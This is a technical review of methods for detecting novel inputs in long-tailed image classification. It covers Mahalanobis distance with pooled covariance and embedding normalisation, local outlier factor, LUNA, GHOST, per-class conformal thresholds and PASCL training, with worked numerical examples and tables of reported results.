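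Real classes differ in shape. In *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025) compared the covariances of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and found larger differences than random sampling would produce. Some classes varied more than average in nearly every direction, and others varied less.

Linderman and colleagues therefore tried a compromise, in which each class has its own covariance but a statistical prior pulls it toward the pooled one. This affects classes with few images most. In simulations with two-dimensional data, the compromise helped when classes differed in shape and had few examples, while fully separate covariances worked well only with enough examples per class. Results on real images were mixed. Compared with pooling, the compromise raised the AUROC from 89.8% to 90.6% on the harder novel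 sets for CIFAR-10, but lowered it from 79.3% to 70.7% on those for ImageNet, which they attribute to overfitting in 768 dimensions. ImageNet has roughly 1,000 images per class, so a class-specific covariance can be unreliable even when there are enough images for it to have full rank. In a long-tailed training set, unlike these, most classes would have far fewer images.

### How uncertain is a mean of five points?

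Pooling doesn't help with the class mean, which still comes from five images. The average of n points has a random error whose variance is 1/n of the variance of a single point. A new member's displacement from the estimated mean combines its own variation with this error, so in d directions its average squared Mahalanobis distance is

d · (1 + 1/n)

even if the pooled covariance is exactly right. For d = 512, that is 614 for a class with 5 images, 522 for one with 50 and 512 for one with 5,000.

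The difference between 512 and 614 is large compared with the variation within a class. Squared distances in a Gaussian class with a known mean have a standard deviation of only 32, so a threshold that accepts 95% of its members is 566. The average squared distance in the five-image class exceeds this. The table gives the share of class members above such a threshold, assuming that no other class is closer.

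| Directions that count | Class with 5 images | Class with 50 images |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12% | 6% |
| 100 | 38% | 7% |
| 512 | 90% | 9% |

The intended false rejection rate is 5%. A ridge reduces the number of directions that affect the distance, since those with a variance well below λ contribute little. The true rate therefore depends on the network and the ridge, and real embeddings aren't exactly Gaussian. Still, the calculation shows that a detector can falsely reject most members of a very small class even if it uses the correct covariance and all classes have the same shape.

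Linderman and colleagues account for the uncertain mean by widening each class's distribution. If little is known about the mean in advance, the covariance for a class with n images becomes approximately S + S/n. For five images, this divides the squared distance by 1.2 and brings its average back to 512. But their score is based on probability density, which is lower near the centre of a wider distribution. On the scale of squared distance, the loss is 512 · log 1.2, or about 93, which cancels nearly all the benefit. Uncertainty about the mean therefore still makes the rare class's members improbable. The model also multiplies each class's density by its number of training images, which lowers a rare class's score further.

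### Does embedding length depend on class size?

Embedding length causes a different distortion. In the preprint *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?*, Peng, Chen and Gu (2026) measured the average embedding length per class in several networks trained on long-tailed CIFAR datasets. In the cases they plotted, tail-class embeddings were about 1.13 to 1.49 times as long as head-class embeddings.

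If two classes have the same spread of angles but one has embeddings 1.49 times as long, that class's embeddings also lie 1.49 times as far from their mean. Under a pooled covariance that mostly reflects the head classes, their squared distances are about 2.2 times as large. If the embeddings are 1.13 times as long, the squared distances are about 1.3 times as large. A class-specific covariance would cancel this effect, because the measured variance would grow by the same factor as the squared distances, but tail classes have too few images to estimate one.

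Other studies only partly support a link between a class's rarity and the length of its mean embedding. Hasegawa and Sato (2023), in *Exploring Weight Balancing on Long-Tailed Recognition Problem*, found a much stronger link in networks trained with weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. The mean training embeddings of tail classes were two to five times as long as those of head classes. Without weight decay, length had almost no relation to class size. *Learning Prototype Classifiers for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2023) reports that the lengths of class means varied widely but didn't follow class size.

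The training method can also create the link by design. The loss in *Feature-Balanced Loss for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (2023) lengthens the embeddings of tail images to reduce the classifier's bias toward head classes. *Imbalance Trouble* (2022) derives the opposite pattern for the output layer's weight vectors, which are longer for larger classes. A tail class with a short weight vector needs a longer embedding to reach the same logit, which may be why the two patterns occur together.

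Hasegawa and Sato also found that the pattern in the training embeddings didn't appear in test embeddings. This mismatch could do more harm than a consistent difference in length. If a tail class's training embeddings have length 1.49 and its new members' embeddings have length 1 in the same direction, the difference in length alone puts every new member 0.49 from the class mean.

So common training settings may produce longer embeddings for rare classes, but this does not always happen. Scaling every embedding to length 1 removes the distortion whether the rare-class embeddings are longer or shorter.

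### Hyperspherical Pooled Mahalanobis

Peng, Chen and Gu combine this scaling with a pooled covariance in a post-hoc score they call Hyperspherical Pooled Mahalanobis (HPM). It works as follows:

1. Pass all training images through the finished network and record their embeddings.
2. Divide each embedding by its length, which places it on a sphere of radius 1.
3. Average the scaled embeddings of each class to get the class means.
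4. Subtract from each scaled embedding the mean of its class, and compute one pooled covariance from all the differences. Add λ to the variance in every direction.
5. Scale the embedding of a new image in the same way, and compute its squared Mahalanobis distance to each class mean. The smallest is the novelty score.

Steps 1 to 4 happen once, before the detector is in use. The method needs at least two images per class, but it does not need outliers or retraining. It does not change the uncertainty of the class means.

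The closest earlier method is Müller and Hein's Mahalanobis++, which also scales the embeddings and then uses class means with a pooled covariance. HPM adds the ridge and applies the method to long-tailed networks. Peng, Chen and Gu cite Mahalanobis++ but omit it from their result tables, and they don't give the value of λ, so the contribution of the ridge is unknown.

Müller and Hein tested scaling on 44 ImageNet networks trained on data without a long tail, and it reduced the FPR95 of 41. Two of the three exceptions were vision transformers whose embedding lengths already matched a Gaussian model's predictions, and the FPR95 of one of these transformers rose from 25.7% to 28.3%. Scaling can therefore discard useful information when embedding length isn't harming detection.

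Müller and Hein also looked at which classes the false rejections came from. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images, one network's rejections came from 634 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes without scaling and 728 with it. They take the increase as a sign that the pooled covariance fits more classes. But if the network had rejected 5% of all test images at random, with 50 images per class, about 920 classes would have had at least one rejection. The errors were therefore still concentrated in some classes with scaling, even though the training set wasn't long-tailed.

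### Separating the two parts of the repair

Peng, Chen and Gu tested every combination of raw or scaled embeddings with class-specific or pooled covariance. Their simplest network was trained without outliers, using only the ordinary classification loss with logit adjustment. The table shows this network's AUROC, averaged over several novel test sets, and includes two scores from the classifier's output for comparison.

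| Score | CIFAR-10-LT | CIFAR-100-LT |
|---|---|---|
| Raw embeddings, class-specific covariance | 46.49% | 50.40% |
| Raw embeddings, pooled covariance | 45.39% | 54.81% |
| Scaled embeddings, class-specific covariance | 77.65% | 71.95% |
| Scaled embeddings, pooled covariance (HPM) | 85.67% | 78.35% |
| Energy | 85.06% | 73.44% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 81.32% | 67.96% |

Scaling the embeddings accounts for most of the improvement. On CIFAR-10-LT, it raises the AUROC by 31 points with class-specific covariances and by 40 with a pooled covariance. Pooling lowers the AUROC by 1 point on raw embeddings but raises it by 8 on scaled ones. On CIFAR-100-LT, pooling raises the AUROC by 4 points on raw embeddings and by 6 on scaled ones.

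Peng, Chen and Gu present the class-specific version as the standard "raw" Mahalanobis score and make their main comparison with it. But the score has used a pooled covariance since Lee and colleagues introduced it, so the second row of the table is the fairer baseline. The choice of baseline makes little difference here because both versions perform at about chance.

The experiment shows that scaling matters, but not that the link between length and class size is the reason. An AUROC of 45% means that novel images tended to score as slightly more familiar than known ones. Longer embeddings in the tail classes could contribute to this, as could short embeddings among the novel images, which Müller and Hein found on ImageNet. In one of their networks, raw Mahalanobis distance missed more than 10% of the images in 10 of 17 sets of artificial patterns, including plain coloured images, which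 tend to have short embeddings. With scaling, it missed more than 10% in none of them. An experiment could isolate the effect of class size by rescaling each class to the same average length while preserving the differences between individual images.

Nor does Mahalanobis distance always fail on long-tailed data, since it worked well on the pre-trained CIFAR-10-LT network of Udayangani and colleagues.

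Across the two CIFAR sets, Peng, Chen and Gu found that HPM beat the raw class-specific score on 20 of 22 networks. Both exceptions were trained on CIFAR-10-LT without outliers. Pooling after scaling didn't always help either. It lowered the AUROC from 57.2% to 51.4% on a CIFAR-100-LT network trained with the outlier method AdaptOD.

### Is simple training enough?

The preprint's CIFAR results are reasonable evidence that complex training often improves long-tailed novelty detection less than it seems to. On CIFAR-100-LT, the plain network with HPM had an AUROC of 78.35%. The best result overall was 82.61%, from HPM on a network trained with the specialised method PATT. Peng, Chen and Gu describe this as retaining about 95% of the best AUROC, but guessing already gives 50%, so the plain network retains 87% of the improvement over chance.

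The plain network's good result isn't always due to HPM. On CIFAR-10-LT, the energy score had an AUROC of 85.06% on the same network, 0.6 points below HPM's, and the preprint doesn't report run-to-run variation. HPM's advantage on CIFAR-100-LT was larger, at 4.9 points. HPM beat the energy score on 15 of the 22 CIFAR networks.

The argument is weaker on ImageNet-100-LT, a long-tailed set of 100 ImageNet classes, for which the novel images come from other ImageNet classes. The AUROCs with HPM were:

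| Training | Outliers | AUROC with HPM |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | No | 63.47% |
| EAT | No | 74.92% |
| COCL | No | 77.70% |
| PATT | No | 80.04% |
| EAT | Yes | 80.18% |
| PATT | Yes | 81.04% |
| COCL | Yes | 81.45% |
| PASCL | No | 88.26% |

With the same detector, PASCL beats plain training by nearly 25 points. The difference must come from the embeddings, so a better distance can't replace better training here. Peng, Chen and Gu call this set a boundary case and don't claim that HPM can replace specialised training in general.

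They also compare methods by a Log Efficiency Score, the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of AUROC to training time. The plain network has the best score on both CIFAR sets. On CIFAR-100-LT it scores 3.08, while the PATT network with the highest AUROC scores 2.03, which implies that PATT took about twelve times as long to train. The plain network's saving in training time is real, but the score is a poor measure of detection because AUROC can only vary between about 50% and 100%, while training times vary by much larger factors. For example, a network that trained for half as long as the plain one and flagged images at random would score higher.

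The preprint's results also don't show whether HPM protects rare classes, because they are averages over all known classes. The preprint doesn't compare HPM with neighbour distance either.

### What the energy score cannot see

Peng, Chen and Gu give a further reason to measure distances between embeddings instead of relying on the classifier's output. The output layer computes the logits as

f = W h + b

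where W holds one weight vector per class and b is a list of constants. If a change δ to the embedding satisfies W δ = 0, the logits stay exactly the same. So do the energy and the softmax probabilities. The set of all such changes is called the null space of the classifier.

For example, if an embedding has three numbers and the two logits are the first two, then embeddings (5, 1, 0) and (5, 1, 9) both have logits 5 and 1, and therefore the same energy. If the nearest class mean is (5, 1, 0), their distances to it are 0 and 9, so a distance score can distinguish them.

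In a real network, most directions can be invisible in this way. Ten weight vectors span at most ten directions, so a CIFAR-10 classifier with 512-dimensional embeddings has at least 502 null directions, and a CIFAR-100 classifier with embeddings of the same size has at least 412. A novel image could be far from all the training data in those directions and still get an ordinary energy score.

The argument shows that the energy score leaves out information, but not that the information is useful. It is useful only if novel images differ from known ones in the null directions by more than the known images differ among themselves. Peng, Chen and Gu found that tail classes often vary more in these directions than head classes. A pooled covariance dominated by head classes would underestimate the variation in tail classes and make their images look too distant. The energy score is unaffected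 by this variation, so it could falsely reject fewer images from rare classes.

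## Can neighbour scores and thresholds be adjusted to class size?

The Mahalanobis distance works poorly for rare classes because five images are too few to estimate how widely a class spreads. Plain neighbour distance ignores spread, so it treats a gap of 5 units the same everywhere, although that gap is ordinary in a class whose members lie 10 units apart and suspicious in one whose members lie 1 unit apart. The score could therefore compare an input's neighbour distance with the spacing of the training images around it. Alternatively, the detector could keep its score and use a separate threshold for each class.

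### Relative density: the local outlier factor

The best-known score of this kind, the local outlier factor, is older than deep networks. *LOF* (Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, 2000) proposed it to measure how much of an outlier a data point is, instead of only labelling the point as an outlier or not. The score compares the density at a point with the density at its neighbours.

1. For each stored point b, find r_k(b), the distance from b to its own k-th neighbour.
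2. Define the reachability distance from a to b as the larger of r_k(b) and the actual distance between them. This evens out random differences between points that are very close together.
3. Define the local density of a as 1 divided by its average reachability distance to its k nearest neighbours.
4. Divide the average local density of those neighbours by the local density of a. The result is LOF(a).

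A value near 1 means that a is in a region about as crowded as its neighbours' regions. A value well above 1 means that a is more isolated than its neighbours.

Suppose embeddings lie on a line. A head class has eleven stored images, at each integer from 0 to 10. A tail class has six, at 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100. With k = 2, a new tail member at 75 has neighbours at 70 and 80, each 5 units away. Each neighbour's second-nearest stored image is 10 units away from it, so both reachability distances are 10 and the new member's local density is 0.1. The neighbours also have a local density of 0.1, so the LOF is exactly 1.

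A novel input at 13 is 3 and 4 units from its neighbours at 10 and 9. Its density is 1/3.5, or 0.29. Those neighbours have a density of 1/1.5, or 0.67, so its LOF is 2.3.

| Input | Second-neighbour distance | LOF |
|---|---|---|
| New head member, at 5.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| New tail member, at 75 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Novel input, at 13 | 4 | 2.3 |

Plain neighbour distance ranks the tail member as more novel than the novel input. LOF gives the tail and head members the same score, because multiplying all the distances in a region by ten doesn't change the order of the neighbours or the ratio of the densities.

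This works only if the tail class has more than k stored images, since each image must have k neighbours from its own class. In the earlier example on a circle, the tail class had two stored images and k was 3. LOF then scores the new tail member at 4.5, the novel input at 5.2 and a new head member at about 1. The novel input correctly scores highest, but any threshold suited to the head class would also reject the new tail member. The smallest class in CIFAR-100-LT has five images, so k could be at most 4.

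The correction also works only if the stored images are spaced like new ones, which they won't be if the network has fitted them too closely. If the six tail images on the line were at 70, 71, 72, 73, 74 and 75, a new member at 78 would have an LOF of 2.3, the same as the novel input. The correction therefore helps a class that is evenly sparse, but it can hurt one that looks compact only because the network has memorised the stored images.

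### LOF on balanced data

On balanced CIFAR-10, LOF did much worse than plain neighbour distance when Sun and colleagues ran both on the same contrastively trained embeddings. LOF had an FPR95 of 40.06% and an AUROC of 93.47%, while neighbour distance had an FPR95 of 11.07% and an AUROC of 97.93%.

Every class had 5,000 images, so there was no difference in class size to correct. LOF also discards absolute distance, which separates known from novel inputs well when all classes are about equally dense. The gap in FPR95 is much larger than the gap in AUROC, which suggests that a minority of known images had extreme scores. Relative density can produce such scores when a cluster is very tight, because an image that belongs to the class but lies slightly outside the cluster is many times more isolated than its neighbours. The threshold must then rise to accept 95% of known images, which also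 lets in more novel ones.

This result is a reason not to use LOF by default, but it doesn't show how LOF would compare on a long-tailed set, where the density differences LOF corrects for are much larger.

### LUNA: neighbourhoods that grow with the class

*LUNA* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces a relative-density score designed for long-tailed data with unknown classes. The method first changes how the network learns its embeddings and then measures novelty.

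The training part is a form of centre loss, which adds a penalty to the usual classification loss:

Σ_i w_y · ‖h_i − c_y‖²

Here h_i is the embedding of training image i, y is its class, c_y is the centre of that class and w_y is a weight. The penalty pulls the embeddings of each class together. Ordinary centre loss weights every class equally, but Cai and colleagues give tail classes more weight so that these classes form concentrated clusters despite having few images.

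The novelty score then compares local densities, with a neighbourhood half the size of the cluster. For a class with 500 images that means 250 neighbours, and for a class with 6 it means 3. The density formula for neighbour distance shows why this should help. Within class y, r_k depends on k divided by n_y, the number of training images in the class. If k is a fixed share q of the class, so that k = q · n_y, then n_y cancels:

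r_k ≈ (q / (c · p(z | y)))^(1/d)

The distance now depends on how typical the input is of the class, not on how common the class is. A single k for the whole bank can't achieve this. With q = 1/2, the neighbourhood is too large for the formula to be accurate, and the distance is closer to a typical distance from the input to the members of the class. Class size still cancels out, because the median distance to a random sample of a class doesn't systematically grow or shrink with sample size. The median is only noisier when the sample is small, and for a five-image class it depends on two or three images.

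Cai and colleagues compare the input with the cluster's core, boundary and second-boundary points. Points near the edge of a cluster have fewer close neighbours than points in the middle, so an edge member would look novel if it were compared only with the core.

They tested the method on public long-tailed benchmarks, including ImageNet-LT and Places-LT, and on a new, naturally imbalanced collection of marine species. They report that it beat the previous best method by 4–6% in accuracy on known classes and by 4% in F-measure when the test set also contained unknown classes. The F-measure is the harmonic mean of precision and recall and depends on both correct labels and correct rejections, so better classification alone can raise it. The gain in accuracy was at least as large as the gain in F-measure, so these figures don't show that the density score improved detection by itself. The figures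 are also averages, which could improve without any reduction in false rejections of tail classes.

### Does centre loss harm detection?

Evidence from balanced data casts some doubt on the training half of LUNA. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without ordinary centre loss. The detector used a small network to combine a Mahalanobis distance on unit-length embeddings and two other measures into a final score. This network was trained on house numbers and random noise as examples of novelty.

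| Measure | With centre loss | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on known classes | 93.40% | 93.11% |
| AUROC, house numbers | 91.63% | 93.72% |
| AUROC, 50 CIFAR-100 classes | 89.55% | 90.79% |
| AUROC, random noise | 99.80% | 100.00% |
| Average AUROC | 93.66% | 94.83% |

Centre loss slightly raised accuracy but lowered the AUROC on all three novel sets. Ray suggests the AUROC may have fallen because tighter clusters make novel inputs harder to separate from the known classes. Ray also suggests that tighter clusters may make the pooled covariance unstable, because a few directions account for most of the remaining variation.

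However, the evidence for harm is weak. The comparison used one random seed per version and found a 1.2-point difference in average AUROC. When Ray trained the version with centre loss on five seeds, its average AUROC ranged from 92.1% to 94.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.85 points. If both versions vary that much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, as large as the reported effect. Another result from the same experiment also suggests noise. Leaving house numbers out of the detector's training should have lowered the AUROC on house numbers, but it rose from 91.6% to 92.2%.

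Compact classes aren't always harmful. Sun and colleagues got their best neighbour-distance results with contrastive training, which also makes classes compact. Unlike centre loss, though, contrastive training pushes different classes apart.

Ray's experiment doesn't directly test LUNA, which weights the penalty by class and uses a density score instead of a Mahalanobis distance. The greater concern is that LUNA pulls hardest on the classes with the fewest images. Five training images can move very close to their centre without new members of the class moving as close. The new members would then look isolated, as in the LOF example where the stored tail images were too close together. Comparing the spread of training and test embeddings in each tail class would show whether this happens.

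### Searching for neighbours within each class

The plain neighbour search ignores labels, so a tail image's k-th neighbour often comes from another class. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, added a separate search within each class. They measure distances between logit vectors instead of embeddings. If d_k(x, c) is the distance from input x to its k-th neighbour in class c, the novelty score is

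r_k(x) + d_k(x, nearest class) − average of d_k(x, c) over the other classes

The nearest class is the one with the smallest d_k. An input looks novel if it is far from both the training data as a whole and its nearest class, or if it isn't much closer to that class than to the rest.

For example, an input with r_k = 4 that is 4 from its nearest class and on average 20 from the others scores −12. An input with the same first two values but an average distance of 7 from the others scores 1. Plain neighbour distance would rank them equally. This score could help a rare class that is sparse but clearly separate, because the large distances to other classes would offset its large r_k.

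Raina and Schmah tested the score on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using small training sets with balanced classes and k = 5. They used a fifth of the images in each class for validation. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over four novel sets of clothing pictures, letters and other characters. A Bayesian network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. Its logits here are averages over 500 samples from that distribution.

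| Images per class | Network | Plain neighbour distance | With within-class search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Standard | 86.0% | 84.9% |
| 50 | Bayesian | 84.6% | 90.4% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.4% | 87.0% |
| 100 | Bayesian | 86.5% | 93.8% |
| 500 | Standard | 92.2% | 94.0% |
| 500 | Bayesian | 92.5% | 96.4% |

The within-class search helped the Bayesian network at every size. It also helped the standard network, except at the smallest size, 50 images per class, where it slightly hurt performance.

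On CIFAR-10 with 500 images per class, the within-class search raised the AUROC of a standard pre-trained network from 81.8% to 90.3%. But using the largest logit as the score gave 90.7%, so the within-class search mostly made up for the poor performance of neighbour distance between logit vectors.

These experiments cover small classes but not classes of unequal size. The score needs at least k images in every class, so the k = 10 that Raina and Schmah used for CIFAR-10 would be too large for the smallest classes of CIFAR-100-LT. Even with k = 5, the fifth neighbour is the most distant member of a five-image class but among the nearest 1% of a 500-image class. Distances to rare classes would therefore still be too large. Making k proportional to class size, as in LUNA, would remove this bias, though a rare class's distance would still depend on very few images.

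### GHOST: scaling by the spread of the predicted class

Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *GHOST*, set out to make detection more even across classes. Their post-hoc score models each class with a separate Gaussian, but avoids the full covariance matrix that a rare class can't supply. For every class, it stores only the mean and the standard deviation of each number in the embedding. The score works as follows:

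1. Find the predicted class, which is the one with the largest logit.
2. For each number in the input's embedding, measure how many standard deviations it is from the mean of the predicted class, ignoring the sign.
3. Add up these deviations to get s.
4. Divide the largest logit by s. A low result means that the input looks novel.

Rabinowitz and colleagues tested GHOST on large networks trained on ImageNet. For each class, they measured the share of test images that the detector accepts and the classifier labels correctly. They measured how uneven this share is across classes by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. If the share averages 80% with a standard deviation of 16 points, the coefficient is 0.2. The table gives the coefficient for one network at the threshold that accepts 10% of novel images. NNGuide, one of the methods compared, multiplies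 the classifier's confidence by the input's similarity to a sample of training images.

| Novel images | GHOST | Softmax | Energy | NNGuide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21K, easy | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 1.35 |
| ImageNet-21K, hard | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 2.28 |
| NINCO | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 2.18 |
| OpenImage-O | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 1.16 |

GHOST had the most even results on all four sets, even though it uses one threshold for every class. It was also the best detector overall, with an AUROC of 95% on OpenImage-O, compared with 87% for the maximum softmax probability. Some of the evenness follows from this better detection, because a detector that accepts more known images has a higher mean, which lowers the coefficient even if the differences between classes stay the same.

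But the experiment provides little evidence about rare classes, because the ImageNet classes are all of similar size. Rabinowitz and colleagues single out as difficult the classes with the lowest classification accuracy, not those with the fewest images.

In a tail class, the standard deviations themselves would be unreliable. GHOST estimates them from the training images that the network classifies correctly, and divides by one less than their number, so it needs at least two such images per class. Even five are too few for an accurate estimate. If each number in the embedding follows a bell curve, the average deviation of a genuine new member is 0.80 when the mean and standard deviation are known exactly. With estimates from n images, the average is larger:

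| Images used | Average deviation | Increase over exact values |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.63 | 105% |
| 5 | 1.10 | 37% |
| 50 | 0.82 | 3% |

The increase occurs because the estimated mean is slightly wrong and some estimated standard deviations are much too small. With two images, the average deviation isn't finite. Summing hundreds of terms doesn't remove the bias, because each is too large on average. A member of a five-image class would therefore need a logit 37% higher than a head-class member's to get the same score. The bias depends only on n, so it would be simple to correct if embeddings were Gaussian, but the random error in the estimates would remain.

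GHOST also compares the input only with its predicted class. If a network trained on CIFAR-10-LT mistakes a truck for an airplane, the score measures how unusual the truck would be for an airplane.

### A separate threshold for each class

All these methods change the score. An alternative that works with any score is to set a separate threshold for each class, using examples of that class. Conformal p-values are a standard way to do this because they control the rate of false rejections whatever distribution the scores follow.

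To test whether a new image x could belong to class y, set aside n calibration images of that class that played no part in training. Compute their novelty scores and the score of x. The p-value is

p_y(x) = (1 + number of calibration images that score at least as high as x) / (n + 1)

If x scores higher than 98 of 99 calibration images, its p-value for class y, p_y(x), is (1 + 1)/100, or 2%. At the 5% level, the detector rejects class y when p_y(x) is 5% or less. It flags x as novel if it rejects every class.

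The guarantee follows from symmetry. If x belongs to class y, then x and the n calibration images are n + 1 random members of the same class, and each is equally likely to have any rank. So the probability that p_y(x) is at most 5% is no more than 5%. The detector can flag a known image only if it rejects the image's true class, so the false rejection rate for every class, even a rare one, is at most 5%.

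But the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), which occurs when x scores higher than every calibration image. A test at the 5% level can reject only if this value is 0.05 or less, so n must be at least 19.

| Calibration images | Smallest p-value | Can reject at 5%? | Can reject at 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.7% | No | No |
| 19 | 5.0% | Yes | No |
| 50 | 2.0% | Yes | No |
| 99 | 1.0% | Yes | Yes |

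A detector can't keep the 5% guarantee for a class with five images and still reject anything, unless it rejects at random. Even an image of random noise that scores higher than all five would have a p-value of 16.7%. A better network or score can't change this, because a new image that belongs to the class will still have the highest of the six scores a sixth of the time. A rule that rejects every new image with the highest score therefore wrongly rejects one genuine member in six. Rejecting a random 30% of these images would lower that rate to 5%, but the detector would then accept 70% of blatantly novel images.

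The detector flags an image only after rejecting every class, so a single class too small to ever be rejected prevents it from flagging anything. In CIFAR-100-LT, 29 of the 100 classes have fewer than 19 images in total, even before any are used for training. Testing only the predicted class would let the detector flag images again, but it would break the guarantee. If the classifier mistook a truck for an airplane, the detector would apply only the airplane threshold, so the truck threshold would not protect the image from being wrongly flagged.

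Calibration also leaves fewer images for training. If 19 of the 50 trucks in CIFAR-10-LT were used for calibration, 31 would remain to train the network. Using the same trucks for both would make their scores too low, because the network has already fitted them, and new trucks would then exceed the threshold too often.

With exactly 19 calibration images, the guarantee is also only an average over possible calibration sets. By chance, a set may contain no unusual images, which makes the threshold too strict. The probability that the actual false rejection rate exceeds 10% is 0.9^19, or about 14%.

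An operator can instead accept a weaker guarantee for small classes. For example, four calibration images are enough to guarantee a false rejection rate of at most 20% for a rare class, but this limit is four times as high as for a common class.

### Pooling similar classes

Several rare classes can share one calibration set. Suppose four snake species each have five calibration images. Together they have 20, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 4.8%, and the detector can reject the hypothesis that an image belongs to the group at the 5% level.

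The guarantee now covers a random member of the group, with all four species equally common. It covers each species separately only if their novelty scores follow the same distribution. Suppose one species varies so much in appearance that its members always score higher than those of the other three. A new member of that species is rejected if it scores higher than all five calibration images of its own species. This happens one time in six (16.7%), the same rate as if the detector used those five images alone. The other three species are never rejected, so the average false rejection rate is 4.2%, which is within the limit.

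Pooling therefore works best for classes with similar score distributions, which may not be the classes that look alike. Relative density and GHOST's scaling could help, since both are meant to put the scores of different classes on the same scale. Using one threshold for all classes is the extreme case of pooling, and most of the calibration images then come from the head classes unless the operator balances them.

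### Testing whether the label is new

The class-wise tests treat every known class as possible until there is enough evidence against it. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) adds a test that starts by assuming the label is new. Its method, conformal Good–Turing classification, returns a set of possible labels, which can include a "joker" that stands for any label not yet seen. The joker stays in the set unless there is enough evidence that the label isn't new.

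The method divides the permitted error rate between choosing among the known labels and testing whether the label is new or already seen. It is named after the classical Good–Turing estimate, in which the probability of meeting a new species is roughly the share of observations that belong to species seen exactly once. If 30 of 1,000 snake photographs each show a species that appears only once in the collection, the chance that the next photograph shows a new species is about 3%. Rare classes therefore help estimate how often new classes will appear, although the estimate assumes that future photographs come from the same source as the collection.

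For a rare class, a set of possible labels can be more informative than a forced decision. If a photograph resembles the snake species with only five images, its set might contain both that species and the joker, the label for an unseen class. Including both reflects that five images are too few to decide between them, but somebody still has to examine the photograph.

### What a looser boundary lets in

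Every adjustment that accepts more members of a tail class also accepts more novel inputs that resemble them. In the LOF example, a novel input 3 units beyond the edge of the head class scored 2.3, but an input near the tail class has to be 30 units beyond the edge to score as high. An unknown species 20 units from the tail class would score only 1.7, although it is much further from any training image than the input near the head class.

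Changing the threshold also trades one error for the other. Suppose that the novelty scores of a rare snake species follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that those of an unknown related species follow the same curve with a mean of 2. A threshold of 0 falsely rejects half of the rare snakes and misses 2% of the unknown ones. Raising it to 1.64 cuts false rejections to 5% but misses 36% of the unknown snakes. Reducing both errors requires a score that separates the two species better.

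Loosening the boundaries around tail classes lets in more novel inputs if many of them fall near those classes, and the evidence on how often they do is mixed. Liu and colleagues found that the novel images their detectors missed mostly received head-class labels, which suggests that looser tail boundaries would let in few more. But Udayangani and colleagues found that most of the novel images in their neighbour graph lay close to tail images, in which case looser boundaries would let in many more.

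## Can training separate rare classes from novel inputs?

If a rare class and the novel inputs near it overlap in the embedding, adjusting the score or threshold can only reduce false alarms on the rare class by missing more novel inputs, or the reverse. Training could move the two apart. Most methods that attempt this start from outlier exposure, which trains the network on auxiliary images that stand in for novel inputs, and add a way to keep those outliers away from the rare classes.

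### Pushing tail classes away from outliers

PASCL, the method of Wang and colleagues, adds a contrastive loss to outlier exposure. A small extra layer turns each embedding into a vector z, and the loss for a tail image x is

−(1/|P(x)|) · Σ_p log [ exp(z(x)·z(p)/τ) / Σ_a exp(z(x)·z(a)/τ) ]

Here p runs over P(x), the other training images of x's class, and a runs over all other tail images and all outliers. The temperature τ is 0.1. The loss is small when x is much more similar to its own class than to anything else in the denominator.

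Suppose a truck has a similarity of 0.8 to another truck, 0.2 to a ship and 0.7 to an outlier. The three exponentials are about 2,981, 7 and 1,097, so the fraction is 73% and the loss is 0.32. If training lowers the similarity to the outlier to 0.3, the fraction rises to 99% and the loss falls to 0.01. The ship has little effect on the loss in either case. At such a low temperature, nearly all the pushing acts on whichever non-truck is most similar to the truck.

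In ordinary supervised contrastive learning, every image serves as x. PASCL never uses an outlier as x, because that would pull outliers toward one another even though they show unrelated things. It also leaves the head classes out of this loss, because Wang and colleagues had found that head images were already well separated from outliers. If included, head images would dominate the loss, since the five smallest classes of CIFAR-10-LT supply only 7% of the training set. By default, PASCL treats the half of the classes with the fewest images as the tail.

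The gains over outlier exposure are modest. The table gives averages over six runs. The false rejection rate is the share of ID images flagged when the detector catches 95% of novel images.

| Training set | AUROC, outlier exposure | AUROC, PASCL | False rejections, outlier exposure | False rejections, PASCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT | 89.77% | 90.99% | 34.65% | 33.36% |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 72.91% | 73.32% | 68.89% | 67.44% |

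On CIFAR-10-LT, PASCL wrongly rejects about 130 fewer of the 10,000 known images than outlier exposure does, averaged over the novel test sets. About half of that gain comes from one test set, the house numbers, where false rejections fell from 16.2% to 12.2%. The rate didn't improve when the novel images came from CIFAR-100. Wang and colleagues' comparison with balanced CIFAR-10 gives a rate of 34.80% for outlier exposure, which would make the average improvement slightly larger.

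Wang and colleagues also varied which classes the contrastive loss covers. On CIFAR-10-LT, applying it to every class reduced false rejections from 35.2% to 33.1%, and restricting it to the tail half reduced them only a little further, to 32.6%. AUROC rose only from 89.5% to 89.7% with every class included, but reached 91.1% with the tail half. So leaving out the head classes seems to help, but mainly at thresholds other than the strict one.

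A training batch may also contain no other truck for the loss to pull a truck image toward. Wang and colleagues train on 256 ID images at a time, and a random batch of that size from CIFAR-10-LT contains about one truck. For the smallest class of CIFAR-100-LT, the average is 0.12 images per batch. The loss can still push a rare image away from outliers, but it has almost nothing to pull the image toward except altered copies of itself.

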